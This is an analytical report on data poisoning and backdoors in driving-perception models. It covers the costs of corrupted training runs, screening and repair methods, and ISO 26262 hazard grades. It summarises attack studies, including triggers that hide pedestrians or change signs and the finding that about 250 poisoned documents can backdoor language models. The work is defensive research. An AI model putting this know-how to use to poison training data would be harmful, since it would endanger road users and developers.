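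The attack also has practical difficulties. The trigger began as a ball of points two metres across, and smaller versions worked much less well. Parsons and Li did not build a physical trigger, and they call doing so an open problem. The poisoned PointPillars detector also scored six points lower on ordinary data than the version they started from. They attribute the drop to the additional training, because the detector poisoned with the random trigger lost slightly more.

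### When changing only the data isn't enough

The strongest evidence that these backdoors are less reliable than they seem comes from *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), which repeated several earlier attacks under the same conditions on four types of object detector. The tests used pictures from a public traffic-sign dataset with a digitally added blue square as the trigger, and photographs of real signs with a physical trigger.

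Later research found that earlier studies had often measured attack success badly. An object detector can draw several boxes around the same object, so it may report a stop sign and a speed limit sign in the same place. Many studies counted this as a successful attack because the detector reported the false sign, even though it had also found the true one. Other studies counted any drop in mean average precision (mAP) as evidence that objects had disappeared, but mAP also falls when a detector draws duplicate or misplaced boxes.

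Dunnett and colleagues therefore checked each sign individually. The table shows how often a sign with the trigger disappeared from the detector's output. In the data-only attack, the attacker adds triggers to signs in the training pictures and removes the boxes around those signs. In BadDet+, the researchers' own attack, the attacker also controls training.

| Detector | Data only, digital trigger | Data only, real signs | BadDet+, digital trigger | BadDet+, real signs |
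|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 93% | 66% |
| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 95% | 62% |

The same kind of poisoned data hid nearly all the signs from one detector but almost none from Faster R-CNN. Although the backdoor hardly worked there, the data lowered Faster R-CNN's score in ordinary testing from 55.3 to 50.4, so a developer might have noticed the damage.

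Attacks meant to change one sign into another can leave a detector reporting both. An earlier data-only attack made all four detectors report the false sign at least 93% of the time with a digital trigger. But Faster R-CNN still reported the true sign in 86% of the digital pictures and 99% of the photographs of real signs, and FCOS did so in 34% and 81%. Planning software that receives both signs might still respond to the correct one.

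On the other two detectors, the data-only attack usually replaced the true sign. DINO reported the true sign in only 6% of the digital pictures and YOLOv5 in 3%. On YOLOv5, this attack was more effective than BadDet+. An attacker who can change only the data may therefore succeed if the developer happens to use a vulnerable detector.

When Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate as far as 100%, the hiding attacks improved only slightly, while the detectors' ordinary scores fell sharply. In the attacks that changed signs, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still detected some of the true signs.

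BadDet+ works better because the attacker changes the loss formula as well as the data, adding a penalty whenever the detector confidently recognises the true class of an object with the trigger. The researchers consider this realistic because many companies pay others to train their models or start from a downloaded model. But a company that only sells recordings cannot change the loss formula.

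These findings don't necessarily conflict with the umbrella experiment, because Zhao and colleagues tested only YOLO detectors. The lidar attacks also varied by detector. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a carmaker uses can't count on success, but a supplier who sells the same poisoned data to many customers may need only one of them to use a vulnerable detector.

### How few examples might be enough

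Experiments with language models suggest that a large training set may not protect a model from a small number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports this work by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more text, would require more documents.

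The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

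Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. They also warn that ordinary evaluations can miss such backdoors.

If perception models behaved the same way, 250 poisoned frames would be enough, or about 0.6% of the 40,000 labelled frames in nuScenes. A labeller who handled 5% of the dataset would see about 2,000 frames, eight times as many as needed. But the result may not apply to cameras and lidar, for several reasons.

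A trigger phrase is the same text every time, but a sticker's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. In one of the DETOUR experiments, a trigger worked 87% of the time at the size used in training, but less than 10% of the time when its width was reduced from 50 pixels to 10. A detector may need to be trained on many versions of a trigger before it responds reliably on the road.

The attacker also needs a more specific mistake from a detector than from a language model, which can produce almost any gibberish after the trigger phrase. The detector has to miss or misread one object while still recognising the others, and it often makes several overlapping predictions for each object. Dunnett and colleagues found that some detectors kept reporting the true sign however much data the attacker poisoned.

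The perception studies also don't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. Parsons and Li used 16 scans, while Zhao and colleagues needed about 1,065 pictures, but their attacks, detectors and datasets differed. To settle the question, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned frames fixed while increasing the amount of clean driving data.

### Finding or removing a backdoor

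Some tools look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Detector Cleanse adds features from other objects to a detected object and checks whether the model's confidence in each possible class changes unusually. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 30 examples of each umbrella attack. It flagged five of the 30 people relabelled as stop signs and one of the 30 people the detector had missed. DJANGO, which searches for a small pattern that makes a model fail, also missed the umbrella backdoor, because that backdoor depends on the positions of two objects rather than a pattern.

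A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, by fine-tuning the model on clean data. Gu and colleagues found early evidence that this may not be enough. After they retrained their US sign model to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was present.

Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training. They had too few results to explain the differences.

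Dunnett and colleagues tested this kind of repair on traffic-sign detectors. They fine-tuned each poisoned detector on 50 or 100 clean pictures, about 2% or 4% of the clean training data, and repeated each test ten times with different pictures. They used ordinary fine-tuning and a variant designed to move the weights further from their poisoned values. In most cases, the BadDet+ attack still hid more than 40% of the signs with the trigger. Most of the attacks that made a detector mistake one sign for another remained a serious threat, including those planted through data alone.

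A carmaker could fine-tune on far more than 100 pictures, but the study doesn't show whether that would work. The researchers also did not try pruning, which removes parts of a network that the backdoor may depend on. At the time, they knew of no repair method designed for object detectors in general. Abbasi and colleagues add that many developers have little clean data they can trust, which limits any repair of this kind. Without the trigger, a developer also cannot measure whether the repair worked.

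## What a ruined training run costs, and when checking the data pays

A ruined training run can waste about $1,000 of computing for a small research detector, or several hundred million dollars for a leading language model. A carmaker is likely to lose more on labels and delay than on computing. Checking the data before training pays if corruption is reasonably likely and discovering it late would be expensive. This is often true for a carmaker, but rarely for a student training on a free dataset.

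### The parts of the loss

The loss consists of the work that a developer has to pay for twice and the income it misses in the meantime:

*L* = *D* + *C* + *S* + *V* + *W*

*D* is the cost of replacing or relabelling the bad data, *C* is the cost of computing for a new training run, and *S* is the cost of the staff who trace the fault and retrain the model. *V* is the cost of repeating the safety tests, and *W* is the cost of the delay, such as lost sales.

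The cost of labelling nuScenes gives a rough price for *D*. The annotators cost $100,000 for 40,000 frames, which is $2.50 per frame, or about $12.60 per hour of their work. Projects in which software proposes the bounding boxes probably pay less.

If one labeller sabotaged 5% of the 40,000 frames in nuScenes, and provenance records show which 2,000 frames that person labelled, relabelling them costs about $5,000. Without such records, the developer may have to recheck all 40,000. If someone altered the pictures or laser scans, new labels don't help, and the developer has to obtain the original recordings or drive the routes again.

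Many developers rent their processors by the hour, so computing has a market price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, customers of specialist rental companies were paying $2.74 an hour for the H100, a widely used AI processor from Nvidia, while the median advertised price was $3.53. One large provider, Nebius, raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

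Repeating a training run can cost more than the first run did if GPU rental prices have risen since. Rental prices for the H100 rose 35% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

### Costs at three scales

Suppose a research group trains an object detector on nuScenes for two days, using one machine with eight H100s. That is 384 processor hours, which cost $1,052 at $2.74 an hour and $1,728 at the Nebius price. The group downloaded the labels for free, so if bad data ruins the run, its largest loss is probably staff time. A researcher paid $100,000 a year earns almost $2,000 a week, and tracing the fault could easily take more than a week. Paying for the labels itself would have cost the group almost 100 times as much as the computing.

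Carmakers seldom publish their training budgets, so an industrial model requires more assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns the number of calculations in a training run into dollars:

cost = calculations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per hour

An H100 processor can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training reaches 15% to 35% of that speed, a share called utilisation. At 25% utilisation, a driving model that needs 10²³ calculations would take about 112,000 processor hours to train and cost about $308,000 at $2.74 an hour. At 15%, the same run would cost $513,000.

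If the carmaker trains this model on two million labelled frames at the nuScenes price, the labels cost $5 million. That is still more than the computing bill if the model needs ten times as many calculations, which would raise that bill to about $3.1 million. A carmaker that labels mostly by software could spend more on computing than on labels.

Computing is the largest cost for the largest language models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that hardware and energy cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, according to Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses estimates up to July 2026 from the research group Epoch AI's database. This suggests that the most expensive run costs about $400 million.

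Staff are also expensive at this scale. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed 47% to 67% of a model's development cost to hardware, 29% to 49% to research staff and 2% to 6% to energy.

A developer who loses the final run doesn't have to repeat all the research that led to it. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of this went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23% and 12% of research and development computing spending, or about $32 million and $27 million in a year. But the earlier experiments keep their value only if they were sound, and a developer who ran them on the same corrupted data may have chosen the wrong design for the final model.

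| | Research detector | Industrial driving model | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the figures | Assumed: 8 processors for 2 days | Assumed: 10²³ calculations, 2 million frames | Estimates from Epoch AI's data |
| Computing for one run | About $1,000 | About $300,000 | About $400 million |
| Labels | Free to download; $100,000 to make | About $5 million | No comparable figure |
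| Largest part of a loss | Staff time | Labels or delay | Computing |

### Why late discovery costs more

The industrial example also shows that the loss depends on when the developer notices the problem. Suppose a subcontractor mislabelled 5% of the two million frames, and the developer can identify which ones. Relabelling these 100,000 frames costs $250,000 whenever the developer does it. The table includes the other costs as well, assuming that 20 people work on the repair at $15,000 a month each, that repeating the safety tests costs $500,000, and that each month of delay costs the company $2 million.

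| When the developer finds the fault | Data | Computing | Staff | Safety tests | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $250,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $250,000 |
| Halfway through training (half a month lost) | $250,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 0 | $1 million | $1.55 million |
| At final testing (two months lost) | $250,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | $4 million | $5.65 million |
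| After release (three months lost) | $250,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 | $6 million | $7.95 million |

The last row leaves out the cost of updating or recalling vehicles, and any harm to people.

Delay makes up most of the later losses, but it is also the least certain figure. If a month's delay cost only $200,000, the total at final testing would drop to $2.05 million, still eight times the cost of finding the fault before training. The computing bill is only about 5% of the $5.65 million, so a developer who counts only wasted processor time will greatly underestimate the loss.

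If the corrupted frames can't be identified, the data column changes most, because relabelling the whole set would cost $5 million, almost as much as all the other costs at the testing stage combined.

### What Chinese courts have awarded

Companies rarely disclose what sabotage cost them, but ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gave a figure in 2024 when it sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Chen (2024), in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, reports that the company accused Tian of tampering with code to disrupt the training of a model. Nobody reported any change to the training data, though some people online called the incident poisoning.

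The interference took place in June and July 2024, according to Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (2024). ByteDance said it affected one research project in its commercial technology team. The company said that social media rumours of a disruption involving more than 8,000 processors and costing tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

The court found that Tian had broken his contract but awarded ByteDance far less than it had asked for. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and forfeit all his wages. This account comes from *挑战李飞飞*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of an interview that Bloomberg published in October 2026. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free processors for other researchers, and admitted that this was wrong. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, which also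 relies on Bloomberg, adds that Tian had considered other people's projects less valuable than his own.

The court awarded a sixteenth of what ByteDance claimed, but the damage may have been greater than the award. A court that finds a breach of contract may award less than the full loss, particularly against an intern. The claim may have overstated the loss, since ByteDance had a reason to ask for a large sum. Neither figure would include the cost of replacing the data, because the data was sound.

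The sum was even smaller in a criminal case in Beijing. In September 2024, an engineer deleted 89 terabytes from his employer's servers, including years of training material for a games department, to make room for an acquaintance's model. The company's administrators took 17 hours to notice. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026). Prosecutors said the company had spent heavily on staff and computing to recover the files and restart training. Deletion is easier to notice than poisoning because the training system stops working.

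### Restarting, removing or retraining

During training, developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. If the corrupted data first entered late in the run, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before that point and continue with clean data. In the industrial example, restarting at the 80% mark would cost about $60,000 in computing instead of $300,000.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint works only if that checkpoint is clean. Training a detector usually involves many passes through the whole dataset, so the bad frames will have influenced its weights from the first pass. Restarting is more useful when the developer trains in stages. For example, if the corruption is confined to the recordings used for a final round of fine-tuning, the developer needs to repeat only that round.

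Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, because European law gives people a right to have their data deleted. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which has to produce the same model as retraining without the deleted examples, from approximate unlearning, which only has to produce a statistically similar one.

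The best-known exact method, SISA, has to be set up before training. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions. If one of ten parts is corrupted, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a tenth as much computing as retraining them all. But each model learns from less data, which may make the combined system less accurate. The method also saves no computing if the corrupted examples are scattered across all ten parts. A developer could put each supplier's data in its own part, but then each model would learn from only one supplier's streets and cameras.

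Approximate methods estimate what a model's weights would have been without the bad examples and adjust them to match. They cost much less than retraining, but Sosnin and colleagues note that the estimates can be inaccurate for neural networks. The developer also has to know which examples to remove, which is often the hardest part when a backdoor is well hidden.

The evidence on repairing a poisoned model without full retraining is discouraging. Fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data left strong backdoors in most of the traffic-sign detectors that Dunnett and colleagues tested. Full retraining is safer, but it works only if the developer first removes enough of the poisoned data from the dataset.

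Adjusting the weights of a poisoned model instead of training a new one may save a carmaker little money. The company has to repeat its safety tests either way, and in the industrial example the computing for a full new run was only 5% of the financial loss at final testing. The developer of a $400 million language model would save far more by avoiding a second run.

### A guaranteed limit on the damage

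A developer might not need to repair a model if the corruption could have changed it only slightly. Abstract Gradient Training, a method by Sosnin and colleagues, calculates a limit on that change. The developer first assumes how many examples an attacker could have altered and by how much. During training, the program tracks the lowest and highest values each weight could have under those assumptions.

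At each step, the program works out the smallest and largest average gradient, Δ_L and Δ_U, that any permitted corruption could have produced. It then updates both limits on the weight *θ*:

new *θ*_L = *θ*_L − α × Δ_U

new *θ*_U = *θ*_U − α × Δ_L

If a weight lies between 1.90 and 2.10, its gradient lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the step size α is 0.1, then after one training step the weight lies between 1.81 and 2.05. The width of the range has grown from 0.20 to 0.24, and it tends to keep growing as training continues.

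After training, the program checks what a model could predict with any weights inside the final ranges. If every such model gives the same answer for a picture, no corruption within the assumed limits could have changed that answer. The method never gives a false guarantee as long as the assumptions about the attacker are true. It may fail to give one even when the model is safe, because it assumes the attacker could push every weight to its worst value at the same time.

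Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera picture. They trained the model on five videos from a Udacity driving dataset, then fine-tuned its last layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. In this test, the attacker could change the recorded steering angles in the sixth video but not the pictures. Fine-tuning improved the model on the new video, and the method gave an upper limit on the model's mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and recorded angles).

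The limit became looser as the researchers allowed the attacker to change more angles, and it was very sensitive to the size of each change. This suggests the method is most useful against small errors in a modest number of labels. A supplier who makes large changes to many angles could exceed any useful limit. The limit also applies to the average error, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous mistake at a single junction.

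Training with the method usually takes less than twice as long, but more exact versions are far slower. In a toy problem with 128 examples and ten weights, the fast version took 2.2 seconds and produced ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation narrowed this to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

Guarantees are weaker for larger networks and for models that choose among many classes, such as sign readers. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. On handwritten digits, an older method that trains 3,000 separate models gave stronger guarantees in every test, but it took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds. Neither method produced a guarantee for a full-sized object detector in these experiments.

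### Screening with a few known poisons

Unlike guarantees of this kind, screening methods try to identify the bad examples before training. Most need some data that the developer already trusts. One needs 10,000 verified images for CIFAR-10, a fifth of the training set. Others need only 100, but a single poisoned image among those 100 made one of these methods perform worse than random selection.

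Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, reduced the trusted sample to 22 images, of which 20 were clean and two were known to be poisoned. Their program first trains a network on a separate collection of pictures, so that it represents similar pictures in similar ways. It then compares every unchecked image *i* with each of the 22 verified images *j* and calculates a score:

score(*i*) = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ

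The weight *w*ᵢⱼ increases with the similarity between the two images, and *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, so the score rises when an image resembles the known poisons more than the clean examples. The program discards every image that scores at least 0.5. On one graphics processor, training the network took about 30 minutes and screening 50,000 images took four minutes.

Tests of SAGE on CIFAR-10 used three targeted clean-label attacks, each of which poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the training set. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and discarded 1.5% to 2% of the data, including 270 to 510 good images. Against models trained on the remaining images, the attacks succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. Without screening, the two stronger attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials.

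An older method, EPIC, cut the success rate of one of these attacks to the same 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images, while SAGE discarded about 900. In the industrial example, discarding 40% of the two million frames would waste labels that cost $2 million.

SAGE did less well on other problems. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it found only about half of the 250 poisoned images, although this lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced success rates of about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. A trigger that works on a third of road signs would still be dangerous. The screening also lowered the model's accuracy, by up to five percentage points when the researchers trained it from scratch, even though SAGE had removed less than 2% of the images.

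SAGE's need for known poisons is a serious limitation. If 1% of images are poisoned, an inspector who recognises every one has to examine about 200 images on average to find two. But professional annotators missed more than 86% of such images in an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, and at that rate an inspector would have to examine more than 1,400. A clean dataset contains no poisons to find, so SAGE is better suited to cleaning up after someone discovers an attack than to routine checks of every purchase.

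The 20 clean examples also have to cover every class. When the researchers chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE discarded 1,500 to 2,200 good images. They did not test what happens if a poisoned image is mistakenly included in the clean examples. They acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though each might then be less effective. None of the tests used driving data, where a similarity check might discard unusual but valuable scenes.

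### Working out the break-even point

Screening pays when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *A* > *K* + *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the dataset is corrupted badly enough to ruin the model, and *d* is the chance that screening catches the corruption. *A* is the loss avoided by finding it early. *K* is the cost of screening, and *G* is the value of the good data that screening discards.

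In the industrial example, the developer would otherwise discover the fault at final testing and lose $5.65 million. Finding it before training costs $250,000, so *A* is $5.4 million. Suppose the developer pays independent annotators to relabel a random 1% of the frames, which costs $50,000, and spends another $50,000 on staff to investigate the differences. If the developer then discards 1% of the dataset by mistake, about the highest rate for SAGE on CIFAR-10, it loses another $50,000 of good labels. With an 80% chance of catching the corruption, screening pays if

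*p* > $150,000 / (0.8 × $5,400,000) ≈ 3.5%

The developer would save $282,000 on average if the chance of corruption were 10%, but would lose about $107,000 if it were 1%. The result depends heavily on the cost of delay. If each month of delay cost only $200,000, the break-even chance of corruption would rise to about 10%.

| Case | Loss avoided | Cost of screening | Chance of detection | Break-even chance of corruption |
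|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial model, costly delay | $5.4 million | $150,000 | 80% | 3.5% |
| Industrial model, cheap delay | $1.8 million | $150,000 | 80% | 10.4% |
| Industrial model, poison that is hard to find | $5.4 million | $150,000 | 30% | 9.3% |
| Research detector | $3,000 | $2,500 | 80% | More than 100% |
| Frontier language model | $400 million | $1 million | 50% | 0.5% |

The research group would lose money by relabelling even 1,000 frames, because a failed run wastes little more than a week's work. It can still compare file hashes, which costs almost nothing. The frontier developer should screen its data even if the chance of a ruined run is only one in 200, provided that spending $1 million gives it a 50% chance of detecting the poisoned data.

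Nobody knows the right value of *p* for a purchased driving dataset. The industrial developer's 3.5% lies between the 1.4% and 26% of respondents who reported poisoning in the two surveys described earlier, so they don't settle whether the developer should pay for screening. The surveys also count reported attacks rather than datasets corrupted badly enough to ruin a model.

Independent annotators also find ordinary data errors, such as the missing labels in the Udacity data, which strengthens the case for checking. A developer should therefore include both errors and attacks in *p*, which may make *p* much higher than the chance of an attack alone.

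The same check is much less reliable against a small backdoor. If an attacker mislabelled only 250 of the two million frames, a random sample of 20,000 would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. But it would contain only two or three on average, and the annotators would probably dismiss those as ordinary mistakes. Final testing would probably miss the backdoor too. The developer would therefore have to compare the cost of better screening with the loss the backdoor could cause after release.

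## How severity depends on the application, from sign display to automated driving

A corrupted perception model may be harmless in a photo-sorting tool but can kill someone when used in a driverless car. Carmakers grade this danger with ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

### How engineers grade a hazard

Engineers start with a dangerous behaviour in a particular driving situation, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian in town. They estimate how badly people in the car, pedestrians or cyclists could be hurt (severity), how much of its driving time a vehicle spends in that situation (exposure), and how many drivers or other people could prevent the injury (controllability).

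| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injury | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injury | Very rare | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injury | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | More than 10% | – |

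The standard gives the resulting grades in a table, but adding the three class numbers produces the same result:

*S* + *E* + *C* = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A

A hazard with a total of 6 or less gets no safety grade. The standard labels such hazards QM, for "quality management", because the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. A hazard in class 0 for severity, exposure or controllability needs no safety grade either.

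Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Cars pass pedestrians every day, so exposure stays the same even if a backdoor's trigger appears in only one image in a million.

The cause of a fault doesn't affect the hazard's grade. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. If poisoned labels had taught a model to make the same mistake, the hazard and its grade would be the same. Engineers also grade a hazard as if the system had no safety mechanisms of its own, so a safeguard they plan to build in doesn't lower the grade.

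ISO 26262 requires more work at higher grades. For random hardware faults, such as a failing chip, its target at ASIL D is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A fault learned from bad data is systematic, so every copy of the model has it. For systematic faults, the standard prescribes design and testing methods but no failure rate, so a carmaker can't show that a trained model meets ASIL D by citing one.

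Alagarswamy and colleagues proposed 50 requirements for AI in vehicles and marked how strongly they recommended each one at each of the same four grades. Keeping the training, test and evaluation data independent of one another is "highly recommended" even at ASIL A.

### One corrupted model in four products

Suppose a supplier's labels omit pedestrians at dusk and record many 30 km/h signs as 80. A developer trains a model on this data, the model learns both mistakes, and four customers each use it in a different product. The ratings below rest on assumptions that other engineers might dispute.

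A city archive uses the model to sort old street photographs on an office computer. Some pictures end up in the wrong folder, but nobody gets hurt (S0), and ISO 26262 doesn't cover office software anyway. The fault could still affect vehicles if a carmaker used the same tool to select pictures of pedestrians for labelling. The tool would leave out people at dusk, and the carmaker's next training set would contain too few of them.

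In the second product, a dashboard display shows the driver the current speed limit. If it shows 80 in a 30 km/h street, a driver who believes it could kill someone (S3), and cars spend much of their time in such streets (E4). But the display doesn't change the car's speed, and the driver can see the houses, the parked cars and the real sign. If practically every driver would ignore the wrong number, the hazard is controllable in general (C0) and needs no grade.

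The result depends heavily on that assumption about drivers. An engineer who thought that one driver in 200 would follow the display would have to choose C1, which combines with S3 and E4 to give ASIL B. Alagarswamy and colleagues assumed that 90% accuracy in heavy rain was enough for their trial audit of a sign display, and added that a more automated system might need a different limit. Their model reached 79% in simulated rain.

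The third customer builds a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At dusk it keeps driving towards a pedestrian it hasn't detected. The injury could be fatal (S3), and the car spends perhaps 5% of its time near pedestrians at dusk (E3). If between 90% and 99% of attentive drivers would brake in time (C2), the hazard is rated ASIL B.

Drivers who trust such a system may stop paying attention. If fewer than 90% would react in time, controllability becomes C3 and the grade rises to ASIL C. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires these systems to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. A driver-monitoring camera may itself depend on a trained model. Alagarswamy and colleagues rated the safety relevance of driver monitoring as medium and considered attacks on it unrealistic.

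The fourth product is a driverless robotaxi. It works in the city centre every evening, so it spends more than 10% of its time near pedestrians at dusk (E4). There is no driver to brake, and few pedestrians could get out of the way in time (C3). With S3 for severity, the total is 10, which is ASIL D.

| Product | Effect of the corrupted model | S | E | C | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo sorting | Pictures in the wrong folder | 0 | – | – | None |
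| Sign display | Driver sees "80" in a 30 km/h street | 3 | 4 | 0 | None |
| Driver assistance | Car doesn't slow for a pedestrian at dusk | 3 | 3 | 2 | ASIL B |
| Robotaxi | The same, with no driver to brake | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |

These grades describe one vehicle at a time and don't increase with fleet size. Robotaxi companies in China and the United States had about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A fault in a shared model is present in every car that runs it. If the fault is a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger could use it against many cars on the same day.

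### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

A detector's mistake doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because it can disappear at several later stages. In most systems, tracking software first links the detections from successive frames and estimates how each object is moving. Other software predicts where the object will go, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and the control system turns these into steering and braking.

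Tracking removes brief mistakes. Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in a tenth of them, at random. A tracker that remembers an object for half a second loses the pedestrian only after five misses in a row. The chance that five given frames are all misses is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

The calculation fails for a model that has learned not to detect people at dusk, because it misses the same pedestrian in every frame and the tracker has no earlier detection to carry forward. A strong backdoor causes the same problem. The umbrella backdoor that Zhao and colleagues planted worked in about 99% of the frames of most test videos, too many for a tracker to fill in.

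A late detection can also cause injury. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. It will stop well short of a pedestrian it detects 40 metres ahead, but if it first detects the pedestrian at 15 metres, it will hit them at about 32 km/h.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had poisoned the system's data, but the crash shows how classification errors can lead to prediction errors. US accident investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car.

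The remaining safeguards also failed. Uber had disabled the carmaker's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The case suggests that, in a system built like Uber's, poisoned labels that made the detector switch between classes could be enough to cause a crash, even if it still detected the pedestrian.

Maps can correct some mistakes about signs. If the map shows a 30 km/h limit and the camera system reads 80, the planner can use the lower limit. But a map can't correct a failure to detect a pedestrian, and it offers little protection against sign errors if the carmaker built the map with the same corrupted sign reader.

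The last protection is a fallback, in which the vehicle abandons normal driving and tries to reach a safe place. China's standard GB 44721:2026, published in July, requires one for automated vehicles, according to a summary by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. In a Level 3 vehicle, which drives itself but may prompt a person to take over, the fallback begins if that person doesn't respond. A Level 4 vehicle must carry out the fallback without human help. Both should stop at the roadside if possible, or in their lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe.

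A fallback such as pulling over helps only if something triggers it. Unlike a broken camera, a detector that misses a pedestrian produces no error message. It outputs an empty road, often with high confidence, so the car won't pull over unless another sensor's data conflicts with that output.

Braking, normally a safe response, can sometimes be a hazard. Gupta and Passerone describe attackers who used electronic displays to show cars fake pedestrians, which could make the cars brake suddenly. A backdoor that makes a detector report objects that aren't there could have the same effect. Braking whenever any sensor reports a pedestrian, the usual protection against missed pedestrians, would make this attack easier.

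### When two sensors learn the same mistake

Carmakers add sensors because two are unlikely to fail together. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person only once in a million. Reliability engineers correct this figure for shared causes with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both systems at once:

*P*(both miss) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

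If two systems each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and only 5% of those misses have a shared cause, both will miss the same pedestrian about one time in 20,000. That is some 50 times as often as if their failures were unrelated.

Training data is one possible shared cause of failure. In nuScenes, the cameras, lidar and radar share the same 3D box labels. If an annotator leaves out a pedestrian, models for all three sensors can learn to ignore similar people. In the dusk example, β would be close to 1 for pedestrians at dusk, so a second sensor trained on the same labels would add almost no protection.

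Software that proposes labels can spread a mistake in the same way. A developer might train a camera model on boxes drawn by a lidar model, and the camera model would then learn to miss the same objects the lidar model missed. Two detectors adapted from the same downloaded model may also share a fault, even if the developer used separate driving data for each.

Other kinds of corruption, such as a coloured sticker or a faint colour pattern in the training pictures, mainly affect the camera. Separate camera and lidar systems protect well against these attacks. A single model that combines data from both sensors may not, because it can learn to rely on whichever sensor shows the trigger, as the "Baby on Board" experiment by Chaturvedi and colleagues suggests.

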